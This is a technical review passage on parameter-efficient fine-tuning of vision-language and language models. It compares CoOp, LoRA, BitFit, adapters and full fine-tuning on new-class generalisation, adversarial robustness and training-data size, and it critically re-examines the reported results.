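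Liu and colleagues also trained models on the base classes of each of the other ten datasets and tested them on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP scores 72.4% and 68.1% on the two halves of ImageNet's classes. Averaged over the ten training sets, CoOp scored 52.6% and 49.2%, while CLIP-CITE scored 72.4% and 68.8%. A prompt learned from flowers or satellite images can therefore do much worse on general photographs than a handwritten one. A developer can recover the whole loss by going back to the handwritten prompt, because CoOp doesn't change the encoders.

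LoRA changes the encoders themselves. *Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that LoRA beats the best prompt and adapter methods by a wide margin when the training and test classes are the same. Farina, Mancini and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models in Two Stages* that this advantage doesn't carry over fully to new classes. Using 16 images of each base class, they tracked accuracy during training for LoRA, BitFit and a method that trains only the normalisation layers.

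Accuracy rose at first on both base and new classes, then kept rising on the base classes but fell on the new ones. With LoRA, the decline began within about the first 240 training steps on both aircraft and textures, while with the normalisation method it began much later and was smaller. Farina and colleagues distinguish this decline from ordinary overfitting, because the models were still improving on unseen images of the base classes.

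The remedy in *Rethinking Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models in Two Stages* is to stop training the normalisation layers early, freeze them, and spend the remaining steps training only the class vectors of the base classes. The new classes keep the vectors that the text encoder gave them at the end of the first stage, so the second stage can't change them. With the same settings throughout, this matched or beat earlier methods on 11 datasets and three sizes of CLIP, both with and without new classes. The paper's supplement extends the result to LoRA and CoOp.

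Broader training data can also protect accuracy on new classes. In *Fine-tuned CLIP Models are Efficient Video Learners* (2022), all the adapted models, including some with fine-tuned encoders, beat zero-shot CLIP on new classes of action in videos. They had first trained on Kinetics-400, a large collection of action videos, so they had learned about video in general before training on the base classes.

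### Doubts about the benchmark

Zhou and colleagues note that CLIP's developers had tuned the zero-shot baseline's handwritten prompt for each dataset using all the classes in the test data, including those that count as new here. CoOp's deficit may therefore be partly due to a baseline prompt that was unusually well suited to the new classes.

CoOp's reported accuracy on new classes also varies from paper to paper. Zhou and colleagues report 63.2%, Yao and colleagues report 68.0%, and the 2025 study of class similarity reports 66.6% after shortening training to 100 passes through the data. All three results are below the zero-shot model's, but the spread of almost five points is larger than the lead of many later methods over their rivals. Different training lengths could explain the spread, since Farina and colleagues' models lost accuracy on new classes as training went on.

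Researchers also typically stop training earlier for tests on other datasets or image styles than for the base-to-new test, to avoid overfitting, according to *Generalizable Prompt Learning of CLIP* (2025), an overview of the field. A method's good scores on different tests may therefore come from different trained prompts. More broadly, Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues found in *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* that leading methods for adapting CLIP with a few images beat simple linear probing only when researchers tuned the settings for each task, using many labelled examples that a developer with so few images wouldn't have.

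Scoring the two halves separately also means that a developer could use CoOp's prompt for the base classes and the handwritten prompt for the new ones. By Zhou and colleagues' figures, this would give 82.7% and 74.2%. The harmonic mean is 78.2%, which is higher than KgCoOp's, even though nothing has been done to make the learned prompt more general. In practice, nobody tells the model which half an image belongs to, and the scores from the two prompts might not be comparable. Choosing among all the classes at once is a more realistic test, but Yao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues base their main comparisons on the separate scores.

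## Tests with adversarial inputs

Adversarial tests, unlike the tests described so far, use inputs found by searching for the changes that would most harm a particular model. Their results conflict. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) found that some PEFT methods resisted attacks on images better than full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues concluded from attacks on text that full fine-tuning is more robust.

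### Attacks on images and text

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers x. The attacker adds a small change δᵢ to each number, and keeps every change within a bound ε so that the picture looks the same to a person. Within that bound, the attacker looks for the changes that raise the model's loss the most:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

A linear classifier shows why tiny changes to an input can change a prediction. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Let ε, the largest change allowed to each number, be 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale. If the attacker changes every number by ε, with the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01/255 = 5.9. Changes of the same size with random signs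 would typically move the score by only about 0.015. A model that is robust to random noise may therefore still fail under attack.

Deep networks are nonlinear, so attackers usually search in steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, moves every pixel value a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has gone past the bound. It then repeats this from the new image.

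Words can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 1/255, as pixel values can, so an attacker on a text classifier may delete words one at a time to find those that matter most, then try replacing them with synonyms or misspellings, keeping the replacements that most reduce the probability of the right answer. No numerical bound guarantees that the altered sentence keeps its meaning, so people have to check the results. An attacker can also mislead a question-answering model by leaving the question alone and adding a misleading sentence to the passage.

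In *Robust Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models through Adapters*, Han, Pang and Wu (2021) made an early claim that PEFT helps against attacks. They froze a pretrained language model, inserted adapters, and trained the adapters first on unlabelled text from the task and then on labelled examples. They reported that this made results more stable across training runs and models harder to fool. Because the method combines adapters with extra pretraining, these results are not evidence that freezing the weights alone improves robustness.

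### Robustness during training

Li and colleagues measured robustness repeatedly during training. They started from a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images and compared full fine-tuning, linear probing and five PEFT methods: LoRA, BitFit, IA3, adapters and Compacter, a kind of adapter that builds its matrices from much smaller ones. The five datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech256 (everyday objects in 256 classes), CUB-200 (200 bird species) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds).

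They measured robustness as accuracy on test images attacked with 15 steps of PGD and a perturbation bound of 1/255. They repeated the attack every 50 training steps for the first 700 steps, because they expected robustness to change quickly early in training.

On Caltech256, accuracy on the original images reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps for LoRA, BitFit, adapters and full fine-tuning. Robustness, measured as accuracy on attacked images in which no colour value had changed by more than one level, typically peaked at about 25% around step 400 and then fell to about 10% by the end of training. It declined slightly more slowly with LoRA and adapters than with full fine-tuning or BitFit.

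Part of the early rise was inevitable, because a model with 256 classes and an untrained output layer is right about 0.4% of the time on the original images and can hardly do better on attacked ones. The later fall is more informative, because accuracy on the original images was still high. Li and colleagues attribute it to non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the class but can be reversed by a small perturbation. They suppose that pretraining supplies features that are harder to attack and that fine-tuning gradually adds fragile ones from the new dataset. The curves fit this account, but the experiment didn't identify the features. Li and colleagues suggest testing the account by attacking images from both the pretraining data and the new dataset.

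### The area under the frontier

To compare methods, Li and colleagues plotted the accuracy and robustness of each saved version of a model. The versions that no other version beat on both measures form a Pareto frontier, and a larger area under it means a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

In an invented example, the frontier runs in a straight line from a version with 90% accuracy and 10% robustness to one with 80% accuracy and 25% robustness. With robustness on the horizontal axis, the area is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.22. A perfect model would score 1. The measured areas were much smaller:

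| Method | Parameters trained | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.13% | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.07% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| LoRA | 1.19% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| IA3 | 0.07% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
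| Adapters | 2.03% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.01% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues conclude that BitFit is best for simple tasks and Compacter for complex ones. BitFit leads clearly on the two CIFAR datasets, but Compacter leads BitFit by only 0.01 on each of the other three. The paper's text puts Compacter 57.5% above the average on Caltech256 and 24% above it on Stanford Dogs, but these figures appear to be swapped, because the areas in the table give the reverse.

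The results don't support a general advantage for PEFT. On Caltech256, full fine-tuning (0.26) beat LoRA (0.23) and adapters (0.21). Averaged over the five datasets, full fine-tuning scored 0.11 and adapters scored 0.10. BitFit had a larger area than LoRA on all five datasets, which is at odds with Li and colleagues' suggestion that methods that change the attention layers preserve robustness better than those that make only peripheral changes, such as BitFit.

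The number of trained parameters doesn't explain the ranking either. Compacter trained about one-thirtieth as many parameters as ordinary adapters, and its area was much larger than theirs on the three harder datasets but smaller on CIFAR-10. Linear probing trained the fewest parameters and had the smallest area on three datasets.

The area also includes versions of the model that a developer would probably not use. Li and colleagues note that simple methods such as BitFit reach higher peaks of robustness but lose it faster. A developer who trains until accuracy stops improving gets the model after that decline, so BitFit's large area is a poor guide to how robust that model is.

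BitFit's learning rate raises another doubt. In the appendix to their preprint, Li and colleagues list rates of 0.000005 to 0.00001 for BitFit in the attack tests, about a hundredth of those for another dataset, DomainNet. Rates this low could have prolonged the early phase of training, when the model is more robust. However, the search procedure they describe could not have produced such low rates, so the listed values may be misprints.

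### A toy model of fragile features

Li and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why training more parameters might make a model easier to attack. In their example, each input belongs to class *y*, which is +1 or −1. It has one feature that predicts the class strongly and *d* weak features, each with mean *ηy* and variance 1. The pretrained classifier ignores the strong feature and averages the weak ones, giving each a weight of 1/*d*. Fine-tuning adds 1/*d* to the weights of *k* weak features.

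By their calculation, the classifier reaches 99% accuracy if

η ≥ 2.33/√(*k* + *d*)

The required η is lowest for full fine-tuning, where *k* = *d*. Li and colleagues infer that full fine-tuning makes a model more vulnerable because it lets the model rely on many features that are each only weakly related to the class.

The calculation treats the added weights as if they applied to *k* new, independent features. In fact they apply to features that the classifier already uses, and doubling a feature's weight quadruples its contribution to the variance of the score. The correct condition is

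η ≥ 2.33 × √(*d* + 3*k*)/(*d* + *k*)

This gives 2.33/√*d* for both the pretrained classifier (*k* = 0) and full fine-tuning (*k* = *d*). The two values are equal because doubling every weight doubles every score and changes no prediction.

The model therefore predicts that the two classifiers are equally robust. With *d* = 100 and η = 0.25, both are right 99.4% of the time. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.5 towards the wrong class, both are right 0.6% of the time. Fine-tuning ten of the 100 weights gives 99.2% accuracy without the attack and 0.8% with it. The fine-tuning method may still have a real effect in the experiments, but this argument doesn't explain it.

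### The same methods on new domains

Li and colleagues also tested the seven methods on ordinary changes of domain. They used DomainNet, which contains nearly 600,000 images of the same classes in six styles: photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art, information graphics and quick line drawings. They fine-tuned a model on one style, tested it on the other five, and repeated this for each style.

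Average accuracy on the new styles ranged from 61% for linear probing to 73% for full fine-tuning. The PEFT methods differed little from one another or from full fine-tuning. As training continued, accuracy on the new styles rose, levelled off and declined only slightly at the end, whereas adversarial robustness peaked and then fell sharply.

Kumar and colleagues found the opposite ranking with a small DomainNet training set. Li and colleagues used far more data and a different pretrained model, and either difference could explain the reversal. Li and colleagues also report each model's highest accuracy during training, which hides any later decline. A developer would need labelled images from the new domains to stop training at that point.

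The average also depended on the training style. Models that Li and colleagues trained on photographs averaged 64% on the other styles, compared with 72% for models trained on quick line drawings. They point out that photographs are closest to the pretraining data. But the test sets also differed, since only the models trained on other styles, such as photographs, had to classify line drawings as a new style.

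### Adversarial GLUE

Liu and colleagues based their conclusion in favour of full fine-tuning on tests with other researchers' collections of adversarial text. One, AdvGLUE, contains altered versions of GLUE examples. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the original tasks, chose the best models by accuracy on unaltered validation examples, and tested them on the altered ones.

The table gives averages for RoBERTa-base over all six test sets and over the five other than RTE, a test set in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA that adjusts the rank of each update during training.

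| Method | Original examples | Altered examples | Altered examples, without RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 88.7% | 36.6% | 35.5% |
| Prefix tuning | 86.9% | 34.7% | 36.4% |
| IA3 | 86.0% | 31.8% | 33.0% |
| LoRA | 90.0% | 30.9% | 32.6% |
| AdaLoRA | 89.7% | 30.1% | 30.7% |
| BitFit | 86.8% | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| Training only the top layer | 76.8% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| Random guessing | 44.4% | 44.4% | 43.3% |

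Full fine-tuning has the highest average of the trained models, but prefix tuning is 0.9 points ahead if RTE is excluded. On RTE, full fine-tuning scored 41.8%, compared with 25.9% for prefix tuning and 22.2% for LoRA.

RTE is also one of the smallest tests. The public part of AdvGLUE has 81 altered examples for RTE, 78 for QQP, 148 each for two other tasks, and 121 and 162 for the two versions of MNLI. Full fine-tuning answers about 13 more RTE examples correctly than prefix tuning does. If the two models' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference between two six-test averages would be about 2.5 points. Prefix tuning trails full fine-tuning by 1.9 points, which is less than one standard error. LoRA trails by 5.7 points, more than twice the standard error, but without RTE the gap shrinks to 2.9 points, about one standard error.

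Liu and colleagues describe all their results as averages over five runs, but 29 of the 30 PEFT scores on RoBERTa-base correspond to a whole number of correct answers, as the score from a single run would. A five-run average would do so only about one time in five. None of the six scores for full fine-tuning corresponds to a whole number. The PEFT scores may therefore come from single runs and the full fine-tuning scores from averages, in which case the PEFT scores are less certain than the reported standard deviations imply.

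Every RoBERTa-base model did worse on the altered examples than random guessing would. That can happen when the makers of a test keep the alterations that fool existing models, because a new model that has learned similar patterns will often make the same mistakes. A model that has learned less can then score higher. Training only the top layer gave almost the same average on the altered examples as full fine-tuning, but accuracy on the originals was 12 points lower, so the similar average is weak evidence that the model is robust.

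With RoBERTa-large, average accuracy on altered examples was 55.4% for full fine-tuning, 55.3% for prefix tuning and 54.0% for LoRA. Excluding RTE, the averages were 52.7% for both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and 53.0% for prefix tuning. Using the larger model raised the average by 19 points for full fine-tuning and 23 for LoRA, far more than changing the tuning method did.

### Adversarial SQuAD

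A second collection, Adversarial SQuAD, consists of Wikipedia passages with misleading text added. Some additions resemble the question, some repeat the sentence containing the answer with the answer removed, and others negate a false answer. The five sets contain about 1,000, 1,000, 2,600, 10,000 and 5,000 examples, so chance affects scores on them much less than it affects scores on AdvGLUE. The scores below are F1, and those for the altered passages are averaged over the five sets.

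| Method | Base: original | Base: altered | Base: loss | Large: original | Large: altered | Large: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89.9 | 79.2 | 10.7 | 92.4 | 83.0 | 9.4 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 87.0 | 77.3 | 9.7 | 90.8 | 81.4 | 9.4 |
| AdaLoRA | 89.0 | 77.7 | 11.4 | 92.2 | 82.8 | 9.3 |
| IA3 | 87.4 | 76.1 | 11.4 | 92.2 | 82.7 | 9.5 |
| Prefix tuning | 87.6 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 91.1 | 81.9 | 9.2 |
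| BitFit | 87.6 | 75.1 | 12.5 | 88.5 | 75.5 | 13.0 |

Full fine-tuning scores highest on the altered passages with both models. On RoBERTa-base, it leads LoRA by 3.3 points in exactly correct answers, which is too large a gap to be due to the choice of questions alone. The standard error of this lead would be about 0.7 points if the five sets were independent.

But full fine-tuning also scored higher on the original passages. When the misleading text was added, LoRA lost 9.7 points of F1 on RoBERTa-base and full fine-tuning lost 10.7. On RoBERTa-large, the two lost the same amount. Full fine-tuning is still the better choice in this experiment for a user who wants the most correct answers, but the results are weak evidence that LoRA makes a model more sensitive to misleading text. The evidence against BitFit is stronger, since it scored lower on the original passages and also lost more when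 the misleading text was added.

LoRA's lower score on the original passages may come from its training settings. Liu and colleagues list a single range of learning rates for RoBERTa, from 0.00001 to 0.00003. Li and colleagues mostly used much higher rates for LoRA than for full fine-tuning in their image experiments.

Liu and colleagues also varied how many layers of RoBERTa-base they trained. Training only the top layer, the top three or the top six gave losses of 14.0, 16.7 and 15.7 points, compared with 10.7 points for the whole model. LoRA lost less than any of these models, although it trains far fewer parameters than six full layers contain. It normally changes layers throughout the network, so the position of the trained parameters may matter more than their number. Raising LoRA's rank from 8 to 16 and 32 produced no steady change in its score on the altered passages.

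The pattern changed again when Liu and colleagues trained OPT, a language model with 13 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples. LoRA scored higher on the original passages (79.6 against 78.6), and full fine-tuning scored slightly higher on the altered ones (67.6 against 67.2). LoRA's score therefore fell by 1.4 points more. But full fine-tuning's 0.4-point lead on the altered passages is smaller than the variation between runs that the researchers report on most of the individual sets. They explain full fine-tuning's advantage by their theorem about disturbances, which concerns changes to weights rather than to text.

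### Fixed attacks and attacks fitted to each model

PGD uses the gradients of the model under attack, so Li and colleagues' fully fine-tuned and LoRA models each faced images made to fool that particular model. AdvGLUE and Adversarial SQuAD contain the same altered examples for every model. They take little compute to use, but they measure how well an existing attack transfers to each model. If the attack's makers developed it against fully fine-tuned models, a PEFT model might avoid some of the errors simply because it differs from those models. An attacker who could query the PEFT model might still find other alterations that fooled it.

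Fitted attacks can make a model appear robust when its gradients give the search little useful guidance, even if harmful alterations are common. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that PGD gives reliable estimates for models without special defences. But they used only one attack and one limit on the size of changes, so their rankings may not apply to larger changes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test gradient-based attacks.

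The two studies also measured robustness at different points in training. Liu and colleagues attacked the models that did best on unaltered validation data. The areas Li and colleagues report cover all of training, including the early versions that were most robust on Caltech256. A direct test would apply a fitted attack to fully fine-tuned and PEFT versions of one language model, and compare versions with the same accuracy on unaltered text.

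### Adversarial training with LoRA

None of these models had learned from adversarial examples. Adversarial training includes them by attacking the model at each step and training it on the results:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f(x + δ; θ), y) over |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

In full adversarial fine-tuning, the trainable parameters θ include all the weights. With LoRA, θ includes only the low-rank matrices A and B and usually the output layer, but the attacker still searches for inputs that fool the whole adapted network.

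*FullLoRA* (Yuan, Zhang and Shan, 2024) adversarially fine-tunes vision transformers that have had only ordinary training. It places LoRA modules in all the main parts of the network and adds a trainable normalisation layer before each one to compensate for differences in parameter size between ordinary and adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet classes, Yuan and colleagues report robustness comparable to full adversarial fine-tuning while training about 5% as many parameters.

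*Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Ghiasvand et al., 2025) introduces AdvCLIP-LoRA, which trains LoRA modules in CLIP on attacked images with only a few examples per class. Ghiasvand et al. report much better resistance to PGD and to a simpler one-step attack than with ordinary LoRA training, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Ordinary LoRA training is an easier baseline to beat than full adversarial training.

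LoRA reduces the memory and storage that adversarial training needs, but it saves less time. Each attack step has to compute a gradient back to the image, through the frozen layers as well as the trained ones. With ten attack steps per training step, most of the computation goes into finding the adversarial examples, and freezing the weights doesn't remove that work.

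## Experiments that vary the amount of training data

Most of the experiments described so far used a single amount of training data for each task, but the ranking of the methods can depend on that amount. Several groups have found that PEFT beats full fine-tuning with a few hundred examples and loses to it with tens of thousands. They nearly always tested on data from the same source as the training data, so their results mainly show how well a model learns from few examples and are weak evidence about robustness to a new domain.

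### Why the number of examples could matter

A model with hundreds of millions of trainable weights can memorise a few hundred examples, including their accidental patterns. In most of the experiments in *BitFit*, full fine-tuning reached nearly 100% training accuracy, and BitFit had a much smaller gap between training and test error. He, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adapter-based Tuning for Pretrained Language Model Adaptation*, tracked the loss on held-out examples during training and found that full fine-tuning overfitted more readily than adapters.

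Training few parameters can also make learning harder. Wang, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Prompt Tuning Enables Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, note that prompt tuning can converge slowly and depends heavily on its starting values. On five tasks from SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, T5-base averaged 57.8 with prompt tuning and 73.9 with full fine-tuning. They report that starting from a prompt trained on six large datasets gave a 16.3% improvement over ordinary prompt tuning, with almost the same number of trained parameters. A lack of capacity therefore didn't cause the low score, although the six datasets may also have taught the prompt something about related tasks.

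The choice of parameters matters as well as their number. On RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, BERT-base scored 72.3% with BitFit and 70.5% with full fine-tuning. *BitFit* reports that the model scored only 62.9% when an equally small set of randomly chosen parameters was trained instead.

### Early results with little data

The GLUE datasets range from 2,500 to 393,000 training examples. The table gives BitFit's validation score minus that of full fine-tuning, in points, averaged over five runs.

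| Dataset | Training examples | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | +1.8 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | +1.4 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| STS-B | 7,000 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | +2.4 | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| QNLI | 105,000 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| QQP | 364,000 | −3.1 | −2.1 | −3.5 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | −2.1 | −1.1 | −1.6 |

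BitFit led in 11 of the 12 comparisons with fewer than 10,000 examples and trailed in 11 of the 12 with more. These datasets differ in many ways besides size, but the same reversal appeared when the researchers trained BERT-base on increasingly large samples of SQuAD.

BitFit's lead on the small datasets did not hold on GLUE's hidden test set, where BERT-large with BitFit averaged 76.5 over the four smallest datasets and the fully fine-tuned BERT-large of Houlsby and colleagues averaged 76.9. Different researchers trained the two models, which may explain part of the change.

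He et al. chose checkpoints (saved versions of a model) on validation data and scored them on separate test data. On four specialised datasets with 515 to 4,169 examples, RoBERTa-base averaged 80.4 with adapters and 78.5 with full fine-tuning over five random seeds. On four datasets with 20,000 to 180,000 examples, the two methods differed by at most half a point.

Overfitting alone can't explain the adapters' lead, because smaller adapters did worse. Adapters with an inner width of 64 averaged 77.2 on the four small datasets, below full fine-tuning, while widths of 128 and 256 averaged 79.3 and 80.4. He et al. suspect that specialised text differs so much from the pretraining data that the model needs more parameters to learn it.

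Another experiment used samples of 1,000 examples from the GLUE datasets. BERT-base averaged 69.9 with full fine-tuning, 71.2 with adapters of width 64, and 72.4 with the best adapter width for each dataset. For RoBERTa-base, adapters outperformed full fine-tuning by 0.3 points at width 64 and by 0.7 points with the best widths.

Liu and colleagues, who introduced IA3, used far fewer examples and a larger model. Their model was the 3-billion-parameter version of T0, a descendant of T5 trained on many tasks phrased as written prompts. They fine-tuned it on 20 to 70 examples from each of nine datasets that it hadn't trained on, and repeated this with five random samples. Training lasted 1,000 steps of eight examples, so the model saw each example more than 100 times on average.

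"Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning" reports that IA3 beat full fine-tuning while training up to 10,000 times fewer parameters. The researchers had already strengthened the full fine-tuning baseline, raising its accuracy from 60.7% to 63.3% with two extra loss terms. One lowers the probability of wrong answers, and the other corrects for answer length. They used the same settings for every dataset and scored the model at the end of training, since a developer with 50 examples can hardly set any aside to choose a checkpoint. Their full recipe, T-Few, also trains the IA3 vectors on other tasks first to give them better starting values.

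### Choosing checkpoints on the test set

GLUE and SuperGLUE keep their test labels hidden and limit how often researchers can submit answers. Many researchers have therefore reported scores on the validation set. Some also used it to choose the checkpoint, so the score they reported is the highest of many noisy measurements.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, measured how much scores rise when the checkpoint is chosen on the test data. They split RTE's validation set in half and trained RoBERTa-base 20 times with each method. They always tested on the second half but chose the checkpoint by accuracy on either the first half or the second. Choosing and testing on the same half raised the average score of full fine-tuning by 0.3 points, BitFit by 1.4, adapters by 1.9, LoRA by 2.6 and prefix tuning by 9.4. This made PEFT look more competitive than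 it was, since full fine-tuning led adapters by only 1.2 points with the same half but by 2.7 with separate halves.

Chen and colleagues list Lester and colleagues' prompt tuning paper among those that used one set for both purposes. The problem doesn't affect that paper's domain-shift results, which come from other datasets.

### Twelve datasets in three sizes

Chen and colleagues then compared the methods on 12 datasets from GLUE and SuperGLUE. They held back 10% of each training set to choose checkpoints, tested on the original validation set, and ran each method with 20 seeds on the small and medium datasets and 10 on the large ones. They tested prefix tuning because ordinary prompt tuning works poorly in models as small as RoBERTa-base.

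| Training examples | Datasets | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | LoRA | BitFit | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 3 | 62.7 | 69.0 | 70.6 | 67.1 | 53.5 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 5 | 79.8 | 79.4 | 77.9 | 79.0 | 74.8 |
| Over 10,000 | 4 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 90.4 |
| All | 12 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 80.3 | 79.7 | 74.7 |

Adapters have the best overall average because their lead on the small datasets is much larger than their deficits to full fine-tuning in the other two groups. In the middle group, adapters and BitFit did not differ significantly from full fine-tuning, while LoRA and prefix tuning were significantly worse.

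The large gap in the first row comes from two of the three datasets, CB and COPA. On CB, full fine-tuning scored 70.0 and LoRA 82.1. On COPA, where the model picks the more likely of two causes or effects, full fine-tuning scored 54.7% and LoRA 66.4%. On the third dataset, WSC, every method except prefix tuning scored 63.46% in all 20 runs, presumably because the models always gave the same answer.

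Chen and colleagues attribute full fine-tuning's low scores to overfitting, because it converged within 100 steps on COPA. But 54.7% is barely better than guessing, so some runs may never have learned the task. They cite earlier work that traced failed full fine-tuning runs to gradients that became too small for the model to learn.

In the last group, full fine-tuning, LoRA and prefix tuning all have a score of exactly 94.15% on SST-2, with no variation over ten seeds. Independent training runs are unlikely to produce identical scores, so these entries may be wrong. But full fine-tuning also scored highest on each of the other three large datasets.

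### Unstable training

Prefix tuning's best runs came close to full fine-tuning on most of the 12 datasets, but its average across runs was far lower. A paper that reports one good run can therefore overstate how well the method usually performs. The other methods' scores also varied, sometimes by more than 30 points between the best and worst of 20 runs on the same small dataset. Chen and colleagues varied the starting weights and the order of the examples separately on COPA, and each alone caused large differences.

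Small datasets seem to make training unstable mainly because models train on them for fewer steps. On WiC, a test of word meanings, models trained on 1,000 and 2,000 examples varied about equally after the same number of steps. The variation first rose and then fell as training continued, and prefix tuning took longer to reach the stable phase. A developer who makes a fixed number of passes through a small dataset may stop before reaching that phase. Training longer doesn't necessarily raise accuracy, though.

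Training fewer parameters within one method also tended to reduce the variation. On COPA, the smallest adapters averaged 68.0% with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, while the largest averaged 65.9% with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Raising LoRA's rank from 8 to 32 lowered its average from 66.4% to 59.8% but hardly changed the standard deviation. These averages fit the overfitting explanation, unlike He and colleagues' results on specialised text, where larger adapters did better.

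### Where the crossover lies

Chen and colleagues also trained on samples of different sizes from the same datasets, to separate the effect of size from the choice of task. The table shows averages over the four datasets that were big enough for all three sizes.

| Examples | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | LoRA | BitFit | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 74.6 | 76.5 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 63.9 |
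| 5,000 | 85.4 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.9 |
| 50,000 | 89.2 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 87.4 |

Adapters, LoRA and BitFit all lose their lead over full fine-tuning between 500 and 5,000 examples. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale puts the crossover at around 3,000. Prefix tuning never leads, and trails by 10.7 points with 500 examples but only 1.6 with 5,000. This is the opposite of what we would expect if training fewer parameters always helped when data is scarce.

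The 3,000-example threshold does not hold generally. He and colleagues, using the same RoBERTa-base model, still found adapters slightly ahead at 5,000 examples, and *BitFit* reported a small lead for its method on CoLA, which has 8,500. Differences in the tasks and training settings may explain the disagreement.

It is unclear whether the dataset size at which full fine-tuning overtakes parameter-efficient methods changes as models grow. BitFit lost its lead at similar dataset sizes in BERT-base and BERT-large, but GLUE has no datasets with between 8,500 and 67,000 examples, so this comparison could miss a considerable shift. The T0 experiments used 20 to 70 examples per dataset, which is too few to locate the crossover. With 1,000 SQuAD examples, LoRA was slightly ahead of full fine-tuning in the 13-billion-parameter OPT model.

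On GSM8K, full fine-tuning's lead over LoRA was much smaller in the larger Llama 2 model, which hints that larger models might need more data before full fine-tuning does better. But LoRA did better than full fine-tuning in Llama 3.1, which suggests that size isn't the only factor. All these experiments with billion-parameter models used only one amount of data per task.

### Adversarial training with few examples

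Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, combined small datasets with noisy text. Their method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the word vectors e and changes every entry by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

e_adv = e + ε × sign(∇ₑL)

The model then trains on these altered vectors. With ε = 0.0001, the changes are about as evenly spread as those caused by swapping or deleting a word. The table gives the accuracy gain in points over ordinary training for DeBERTa-v3 (a relative of BERT) on a small part of Banking77, a dataset of customers' questions to a bank.

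| Method | Unaltered text | Words replaced | Words deleted | Words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | +23.6 | +18.8 | +18.7 | +17.1 |
| BitFit | +16.0 | +11.2 | +12.8 | +11.3 |
| Adapters | +13.3 | +9.4 | +9.8 | +6.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.8 |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the adversarial examples have a more focused effect when few parameters can change, whereas full fine-tuning overfits to them. But every method improved more on unaltered text than on noisy text, so training on these examples seems mainly to have helped the PEFT models learn the task rather than resist noise.

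Those models had a lot left to learn. In a related experiment with BERT-base, LoRA reached an accuracy of 36.3% when trained on 5% of Banking77 (about 500 examples for 77 classes), compared with 91.6% on the full dataset. Adversarial training raised accuracy by 7.0 points with 5% of the data and by 0.2 points with all of it. Cohen and colleagues state one learning rate, 0.0001. *BitFit* tried no lower rate than this for its own method, because training at lower rates converged very slowly on some tasks. Incomplete training may therefore explain some of PEFT's gains. The comparison with full fine-tuning also gives only gains, not accuracies, so full fine-tuning could have been more accurate both with and without adversarial training.

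Making a model robust to typing errors requires a different kind of training example. Deleting the "a" from "card" turns one token into two, "c" and "rd", whose vectors are far from the original. Cohen and colleagues therefore also trained on misspelled sentences, using the gradient to choose the most harmful misspelling. With LoRA and 1,000 examples from BLESS, a test of relations between words, this raised accuracy on words with a missing letter from 60.7% to 65.1%. Training with only the vectors altered gave 60.8%.

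### Few examples and new domains

A model can improve on data similar to its training data while becoming less robust. When Awadalla and colleagues fully fine-tuned models on more SQuAD examples, scores on SQuAD rose but effective robustness fell. PEFT's lead with 500 examples therefore doesn't show that it would also lead in a new domain.

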